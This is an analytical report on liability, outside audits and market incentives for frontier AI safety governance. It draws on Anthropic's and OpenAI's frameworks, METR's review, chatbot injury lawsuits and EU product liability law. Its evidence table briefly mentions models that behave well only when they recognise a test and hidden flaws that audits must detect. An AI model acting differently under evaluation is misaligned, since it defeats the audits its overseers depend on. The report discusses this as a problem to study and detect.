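# Liability, Outside Audits and Customer Trust as Business Arguments for AI Safety Governance

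## The three business arguments and the terms they use

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, a document in which the company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a specified level of danger. Following a framework takes staff time and testing, and can sometimes delay a release. Some researchers and insurers argue that it pays for itself, provided outsiders can check the work. They expect it to reduce a developer's lawsuit losses and insurance premiums, let independent auditors see whether its models are safe, and attract customers and capital.

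Two papers make the case at length. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence as ways to govern AI through financial incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors for frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. AVERI does not plan to sell audits, but *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) lists an AI insurer among its funders. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that insure, test or review AI systems. These co-authors know the subject well, and some of their employers would gain if such audits became common.

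### What an auditor would read

These advocates want developers to have auditable governance, meaning written safety rules, decision procedures and records that a qualified outsider can check against what the company did. Without records, an outsider has nothing to check, even if the company has excellent habits. The outsider also needs to examine what the company did because a company may ignore even good rules.

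Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a safety framework since September 2023. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

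OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in a similar way, with two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject. Some of this is no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a further framework explaining how its practices align with California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

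Anthropic's decision in February 2026 on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 gives an idea of the records. The threshold, which had been in the company's policy since March 2025, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks of that model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

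Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report explained that Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests that they could not be used to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. In one test, the model sped up low-level code 427-fold, well above the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the policy's public log its decision that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, and acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective.

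METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the part of the Risk Report that rested on this survey. Anthropic gave METR's staff the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review and some results of its internal monitoring. The public already knew that five of the 16 respondents had first given a different answer and that Anthropic had gone back to them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five never directly answered the question. The reviewers also saw that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at zero.

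METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the report established this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's correction.

Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision. Under the current version, the threshold is met if models can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and reported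 signs that automated research was speeding up. An auditor therefore has to record which version of the rules applied to a decision, and which models and dates a finding covers.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and publication

The code-speeding test was an evaluation of what a model can do. Other evaluations measure how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives its user. A developer can run evaluations on its own products.

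In an audit, a qualified outsider uses non-public information to check systematically whether stated claims are true or standards are met. An audit may include evaluations, but the auditor also reads minutes, questions staff and compares what a company promised with what it did. METR's review fits this definition, if narrowly, since it covered one section of one report. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify.

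Certification often follows an audit. Tomei and colleagues define it as formal recognition that a company meets a specific benchmark or quality standard. That requires a standard with a pass mark. METR had none to apply, so it published a list of agreements and objections. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This description is not certification, which would have to come from a body that had checked OpenAI's approach against the standard.

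Mere publication means that the developer releases its own account, which readers can only accept or reject. For example, anyone could read that none of 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but someone had to see the form to learn how it worded the choices. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication can ever be enough, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and interpreting the rest takes expertise.

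### The liability argument

Nobody yet knows how much precaution a court will expect of a company that builds or uses frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to want audits. A company that follows a recognised, independent assessment can document reasonable care in advance instead of having to reconstruct it for a jury after someone has been hurt. They apply this argument mainly to businesses that adopt AI. They describe a vaguer benefit for developers, "legal clarity, potentially in the form of evidentiary support in court".

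Insurance is the other route. Insurers struggle to price frontier AI because its risks are new, poorly understood and possibly enormous, and some refuse to cover it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the standardised data that underwriters lack. Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as a precedent because cyber insurers charge careless firms more or turn them away. They also cite commercial landlords who put on new roofs to negotiate lower premiums. Brundage told Kahn that investors could sue a listed AI company that employed no auditors if a failure later sank its share price.

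For a developer to gain financially from governance, the governance must prevent harm, courts or insurers must give credit for it, and the credit must exceed both the cost of the programme and any new exposure it creates. Such exposure can arise because a record that proves care can also prove that the company knew of a danger. A developer might profit for a while even if its governance prevented no harm, since a court could still credit orderly procedures. An insurer could not offer discounts for useless practices for long, because it would lose money on claims.

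### The audit argument

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developer and users intend, even when nobody is watching. A developer that judges its own model's alignment also faces release deadlines and competition, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders are free of that pressure and less prone to groupthink. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States, who found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Tomei and colleagues add that an audit is a middle way between full secrecy, which prevents scrutiny, and full disclosure, which could reveal proprietary technology.

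This argument requires that outsiders get enough access, that their methods detect misalignment, and that they report what they find. In the METR review, METR's staff saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic also held a general right to veto publication, which it did not use and which METR wants future agreements to drop. Under its current policy, Anthropic forbids external reviewers from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish freely, including criticism.

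A customer cannot tell from a clean audit report whether a model is aligned. Auditors will deliver the same report if the model is aligned, if they could not examine it, if their tools were too poor to find problems, or if they found problems and kept quiet.

### The premium argument

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers that pass rigorous audits gain a competitive advantage, especially when they sell to governments and regulated industries. They fear that a lack of audits will lead to adverse selection, in which careless sellers make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost and buyers cannot tell them apart. Tomei and colleagues expect companies that reduce risk to attract capital, secure better terms and win more procurement contracts. They also expect rivals to notice and copy these companies, which would make the whole industry safer.

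A market premium here means the higher prices, extra sales or cheaper capital that a company gains because buyers or investors believe its AI is more trustworthy. It exists only if buyers value safety, can tell which companies provide it, and pay enough to cover its cost. "Safety" covers several kinds of protection, and buyers may not value them all. A bank may pay more for a model that does not leak its clients' data but care little whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, because that harm would mostly fall on other people.

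The hope that rivals will follow is also in tension with the hope of charging a premium. Once every serious competitor holds the same certificate, no one can charge extra for it. Brundage and colleagues seem to accept this, since they hope audits will become a normal part of entering the market. The reward for passing is then that customers keep buying, which may still be worth a great deal.

### What would count as evidence

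Each premise can fail separately, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance prevents harm | Well-governed developers have fewer or smaller incidents than similar companies | Incident rates do not differ, or differ only because careful companies volunteer |
| Courts or insurers credit it | Rulings or statutes that treat it as reasonable care; lower premiums for audited companies | Courts give it no weight; insurers exclude AI whatever the governance |
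| The credit exceeds the cost and the added exposure | Savings on damages and premiums that outrun the bill | Plaintiffs win with the developer's own safety records |
| Outsiders get enough access | Auditors see models, training records and staff | Auditors work from public products or company summaries |
| Their methods detect misalignment | Auditors find flaws that experimenters planted and hid | Auditors miss planted flaws, or models behave well only when they recognise a test |
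| Auditors report honestly | Harsh findings appear in print, even about paying clients | Findings grow milder when the audited company pays |
| Buyers value safety | Between similar products, buyers pick the safer one | Purchases follow price and capability alone |
| Buyers can tell who has it | Certified sellers prove safer than uncertified ones | Certified sellers prove no safer, or worse |
| Buyers pay enough | Extra revenue or cheaper capital exceeds the cost of governance | People praise safety in surveys and then buy something else |

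Most of the evidence about premiums and certificates comes from older industries. It can show that a mechanism works there, but AI buyers, insurers or courts may behave differently.

### Private gain and social gain

Even if all nine premises held, they would establish only that governance is profitable for the company, and whether it benefits society is a separate calculation. Suppose an audit programme costs a developer $20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls by $50 million a year, which leaves society $30 million better off. But if courts would make the developer pay for only a fifth of the harm, the programme saves it $10 million a year in expected damages. That is a net loss of $10 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would cancel the programme.

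A developer can also benefit at someone else's expense. It may win a contract because it has a certificate, even though a rival is just as safe. A court may excuse it from liability because its paperwork was in order, leaving the injured person to bear the loss.

Tomei and colleagues set out the private side in a formula for the value of an AI investment to one market actor:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

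RAV stands for risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the average financial return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely that return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A credible audit can raise RAV by reducing σ(X), even if the expected return stays the same. Harm to strangers affects RAV only if the investor has to pay for it, so the three authors do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

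The gap is wider for frontier AI because the danger to the public depends on what all the developers do. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping an earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It argued that if one company paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That reasoning suits a company that wants to continue, but the risk to the public does depend on every developer. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in voluntary audits, which burden the careful companies that sign up but leave the public exposed to those that don't. A premium could cover the full cost of one developer's audit while the riskiest model on the market remained unexamined.

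## What AI developers can be sued for, and when good governance counts

The imaginary developer cancelled its audit programme because courts would have made it pay for only a fifth of the harm. In practice, that share depends on which legal claims an injured person can bring. In some claims, a judge or jury examines how carefully the developer tested its model, while in others the developer pays for a defective product however careful it was.

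Safety governance matters mainly for claims over injury and death, and for claims by shareholders who lose money when a safety failure becomes public. Much of a developer's legal exposure is unrelated to safety. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and an audit for dangerous behaviour would not have reduced that amount.

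### Negligence

To win in negligence, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. American lawyers often explain the standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A company owes the precaution if

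B < P × L

Where a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the drop in probability that it brings.

Suppose an outside audit would cost a developer $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1.5%. The audit would reduce expected harm from $10 million to $7.5 million a year. That $2.5 million reduction exceeds the audit's cost, so a court could find the developer negligent for going without one. But if the audit cut the chance only to 1.7%, it would save $1.5 million, and a reasonable developer could skip it. Nobody can yet measure a frontier model's accident risk to a fraction of a percentage point. Judges also seldom give juries this formula. They usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and each side's experts can easily disagree about that.

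The plaintiff in this example would also struggle to prove causation. Plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, but three of every four accidents that unaudited developers have would have happened even with an audit. A 25% chance that an audit would have prevented this accident is too low, so the plaintiff would need evidence about the particular failure, for instance that auditors routinely run the test that would have exposed it. A developer can therefore be careless in skipping an audit and still pay no damages, which weakens its financial reason to buy one.

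A developer might also point out that none of its competitors buys such audits. Hand had rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. Radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs, but Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a receiver cost little and that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

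A developer that does what its rivals do, or follows a published standard, can cite that as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that the practice or standard was inadequate. Jurors might be especially sceptical of a custom among a handful of frontier developers that wrote their own safety frameworks.

Even so, a careful developer can save a lot of money under negligence law. If a court accepts that the audited developer in the example took reasonable care, the developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. A $2 million audit could then reduce its expected liability from $10 million a year to zero.

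### Defective products

Under strict product liability, the same audit is worth far less to the developer. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that must pay for every accident saves only the $2.5 million in harm that the audit prevents, or $500,000 after paying the auditor, and still owes the other $7.5 million.

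Developers dispute that chatbots are products. Courts have typically treated software as a service, as Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, and strict liability has traditionally covered goods. The first important ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went against the developer. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, and a federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the holding applies only to defects in the app's design, not to the ideas the app expresses.

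The question remains open elsewhere. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its California filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Google argued in another California case that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, as Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in May.

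If a chatbot is a product, the value of a developer's safety records depends on how the court defines a defective design. Many states use a risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Testing records are central to that comparison. They may show that the developer tried a stricter filter and found that it also blocked people asking for help, or that an earlier version of the model was just as useful and less dangerous.

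Records matter even more in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer with no record of its design choices would struggle to prove this.

This test is hard to apply to AI models, because no programmer writes the harmful output. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative model makes the choices it does. A plaintiff may therefore find it hard to say what the developer should have designed differently inside the model. A plaintiff can much more easily propose a safeguard outside the model, such as an age check, a rule that ends conversations about self-harm, or a human who reviews alarming chats. Experiments with such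 safeguards would matter more to the case than an explanation of how the model works internally.

Under the alternative, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Extensive test results hardly help the developer, since an ordinary user has never seen them. Ayanian notes that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, rely on this test.

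In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. In other cases, the jury must weigh risks and benefits. Adam Raine's parents can argue that anyone knows a homework helper should not discuss methods of suicide with a child. OpenAI can reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a neural network behaves over thousands of messages. If the court agrees with the parents on this point, much of OpenAI's evidence about its testing becomes irrelevant to this claim.

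Florida courts are less favourable to a developer with good records. The state Supreme Court adopted the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), although the parties may still present evidence about alternative designs.

Customers cannot see how hard a developer works on safety, which is one reason to make developers pay for harm regardless of fault. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem, in which a professional, such as a doctor, asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe. The system has sound information and answers correctly with probability ρ. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. If a fifth of such treatments are harmful and ρ is 0.8, 2.7% of the treatments the system approves will be harmful. Raising ρ to 0.9 cuts this to 1.3%.

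The doctor cannot observe what the developer spends on raising ρ, so if the doctor bears all the liability, the developer has no reason to spend anything. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to spend, but gives the doctor less reason to check the answers. The three economists favour putting liability on the professional only when it is critical that the professional checks the answers. They also cite an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which making users alone liable works well if they can afford to pay for harm and can see how much the manufacturer invests in safety. In principle, a credible audit could make that investment visible, and so give developers some of the incentive to invest that liability gives them now.

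### Punitive damages and compliance with regulations

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have shared in the misconduct. A developer that looked for dangers and fixed the ones it found has a good defense against such a claim, even if it made a careless mistake.

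That answer could be worth a lot of money. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution allows few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, a bereaved family awarded $20 million in compensation could receive another $180 million in punitive damages, though the court expected lower ratios where the compensation is already substantial.

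American law gives companies direct credit for good governance in one field, employment discrimination. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if the manager acted against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey federal discrimination law. An AI developer would have to persuade a court to apply that rule to injury cases.

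A recent verdict against Tesla gives some idea of the sums involved. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system. Juries do not usually give reasons, so outsiders don't know what these jurors thought of Tesla's testing.

Complying with regulations is seldom a complete defense either. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care or that a product is not defective, and let the jury decide whether the regulation was strict enough. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug kept her damages award even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label.

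Congress can block some lawsuits by overriding the state law behind them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court threw out a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because federal law bars states from adding to the requirements the FDA sets when it approves a medical device. Frontier AI developers have no comparable federal approval. Unless a legislature grants them a safe harbor, complying with a law such as California's frontier AI statute gives them useful evidence but not immunity.

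### Directors' oversight duties

Shareholders can sue a company's directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out this duty of oversight in *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings, but not if they are merely careless.

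*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first kind of failure. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive test results for contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure that required managers to tell it about them. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had followed federal food safety rules. Delaware's Supreme Court replied that following those rules did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety, and it let the case go ahead.

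In these shareholder suits, a working reporting system is a defence. Anthropic sends its Risk Reports and the internal criticism of them to its board, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions made under its framework. If these procedures operate as described, shareholders would find it very hard to claim that the directors had no system. They would instead have to show that the directors saw a serious warning and deliberately did nothing.

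The required standard is low, however. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued its directors, complaining that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had made committees responsible for cybersecurity, and a committee's poor reporting did not prove bad faith. A modest oversight system would probably protect an AI developer's directors too, so this rule gives them a reason to have some governance but little reason to pay for an excellent audit.

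Few of these claims succeed, but those that courts allow to proceed can be expensive. Boeing's directors settled a suit over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021. Insurers paid the money to Boeing because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. The families of people killed in the two crashes had to bring their own claims.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

As of early December 2026, no injury case against a frontier AI developer has reached a verdict. No court in these cases has decided whether a developer's safety process counts in its favor, or whether an audit or a safety framework amounts to reasonable care. The cases have so far produced procedural decisions, a ruling on whether one complaint could proceed, and settlements.

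The *Garcia* ruling went furthest in addressing the legal questions. The judge allowed wrongful death, deceptive practices and other claims to continue and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She was also not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so evidence of careful testing could not have helped the company at that stage.

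In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Companies settle for many reasons, including publicity and legal fees, so the settlements are weak evidence of how a jury would have judged Character.AI's precautions.

In *Raine*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. OpenAI first disputed causation. It blamed risk factors that Adam had described from the years before he used ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury might conclude from that number that a safeguard worked, or that OpenAI's software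 had repeatedly detected signs of danger and OpenAI had built nothing to stop the conversation or bring in a human.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's parents and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put all twelve suits on hold until a trial judge took them over, and barred the parties in the meantime from filing motions over discovery or whether the complaints were legally sound.

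Safety governance will matter in these cases. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or guardrails, and they expect discovery to cover terabytes of data. Coordination lets one judge decide for the whole group whether ChatGPT is a product and which test of defectiveness applies. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on the same day.

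One of the coordinated cases has a counterpart in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with paranoid delusions, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court. The federal suit alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before launching GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used.

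OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. He refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling was procedural, but one of his reasons bears on safety testing. He wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew or should have known about the risk, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to Soelberg and the danger to his mother. Internal evaluations would be obvious evidence of that knowledge. They could show that OpenAI looked properly for a risk and found nothing, or that it found the risk and didn't warn about it.

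OpenAI is using the knowledge requirement in its defence in another case. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI said it had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May. This temporary order did not settle whether OpenAI had acted with reasonable care before the suspension.

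### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An older AI system can also be covered if a later update substantially modifies it.

The directive imposes strict liability for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover a company's lost profits. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable uses and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release.

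A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, which would be hard for a person with no access to the developer's files. The directive therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the developer to present the material in an understandable form.

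The other kind of help is a set of rebuttable presumptions. A court will presume that a product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court will also presume causation. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving the case because of technical complexity can get a presumption of defect, causation or both, but must first show that the defect or the causal link is likely. This provision could matter a great deal for AI models, because their developers often cannot explain a particular output.

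Good records help a developer comply with a disclosure order and rebut a presumption, but they do not excuse a defective product. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. A developer cannot establish that defence just by proving that its own staff missed the problem in good faith.

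The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Courts would have presumed fault in some cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal, as De Chiara and colleagues note. Injured parties depend on each country's own rules for claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those for a business's financial losses.

### Does documentation reduce exposure?

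*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. It cites *The T.J. Hooper* for the principle that courts judge conduct more by what is reasonable than by what is customary, so they may use a voluntary standard to measure reasonable care. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A supplement to the framework advises developers to have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that a developer without such a plan already breaches its duty of care and would be liable for the damage that follows.

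This is a reasonable argument that a missing safeguard can create liability, though no court has yet held that a developer must follow the NIST framework. It is a weaker argument that a documented safeguard protects a developer from liability. If custom could not excuse the tug owners, following a voluntary standard cannot guarantee an AI developer's defence either. A plaintiff would also have to prove that a halting plan would have prevented the injury, which would be difficult if the danger became apparent only after months of use.

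The rest of their evidence comes from other industries and supports the claim unevenly. For nuclear power, they cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good governance records can significantly reduce exposure. Such expert opinion deserves some weight, but it concerns nuclear operators and does not compare what companies with and without such records paid. American nuclear operators' liability is also capped by statute. AI developers have no such cap, and keeping better records would not give them one. Kierans and colleagues also conclude from nuclear law that companies should be liable for harm by third parties if the companies' own security was inadequate, which would increase developers' exposure.

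The paper credits mandatory software documentation in aviation with reducing uncertainty about liability, but gives no figures on lawsuits, settlements or premiums. Its healthcare example may even count against its thesis. When an AI system contributes to a patient's injury, according to the paper, courts struggle to tell whether the doctor or the software was at fault. The injured patient normally has the burden of proof, so this confusion can protect the software developer. Clearer records would help courts reach the right answer, which would sometimes be that the developer must pay.

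The paper also treats liability mostly as a matter of reasonable care, and so overstates how much documents help a developer defend against a strict liability claim. It says the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive left European claimants' access to evidence unclear, but it does not analyse the revised Product Liability Directive, which gives many of them that access. European developers will therefore have to produce relevant records, including unflattering ones.

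Kierans and colleagues have a stronger argument where the developer's conduct or knowledge matters legally. A developer facing a negligence claim, a demand for punitive damages or California's risk-utility test is better off with a record of sensible decisions than with no record. They advise developers to document every capability they discover and every safety measure they take. This is good legal advice for a developer that fixes the dangers it records, but if it releases the model without fixing them, its own records give the plaintiff proof that it knew.

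## How audit records and safety claims can increase liability

The strongest objection to the liability argument is that an audit gives plaintiffs proof of what the company knew. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its chatbot stops recommending crisis lines in very long conversations. The developer launches the chatbot unchanged in April, and a user dies in June. The family's lawyers may need only the audit report to show what the company knew, whereas without it they would have to piece together what its staff understood.

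### Who can read an audit report

Lawyers get such documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over material the other requests. In American federal courts, a plaintiff can demand anything relevant to the case and proportionate to what is at stake, including emails, chat messages and test logs, unless a privilege protects it. The plaintiff can also subpoena the auditor. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them.

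Attorney-client privilege is the best-known exception. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, but not the facts they discuss. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer about a failed safety test, the company can keep that conversation private, but the engineer must still answer a plaintiff's questions about the test.

A developer could have its lawyers hire the auditor, hoping that the report would then count as legal work. Capital One tried something similar after a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant's report was work product, or material prepared because of litigation. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such investigations,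 and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. An annual safety audit looks even less like litigation work, since the developer would have ordered it anyway.

A company also generally loses attorney-client privilege if it reveals the substance of a communication to an outsider. Work product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), an appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing documents to its independent auditor. But a developer that wants an audit to reassure customers, insurers or regulators has to show it to them, so it can rarely keep the same report from plaintiffs.

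Companies have asked courts for a separate privilege for self-critical analysis, arguing that people won't examine their own mistakes honestly if an opponent may read the result. A federal judge in Washington accepted this argument in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970) and kept the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews from a plaintiff. Most courts have since rejected the privilege or narrowly limited it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews, because companies have many other reasons to do them.

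Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally cannot use a fix made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault.

This rule has gaps that matter to AI developers. Many courts do not extend it to the investigation that led to the repair. If a developer fixes a model after one user's injury but before another's, the rule does not cover the fix in the second user's case. California's Supreme Court also held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability, so plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence against the company.

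### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, two juries found against social media companies after seeing large amounts of internal research. A federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the platforms' design and the companies' own conduct. Once judges allowed these claims, the plaintiffs could demand internal files through discovery, which is "where the cases were won", according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*.

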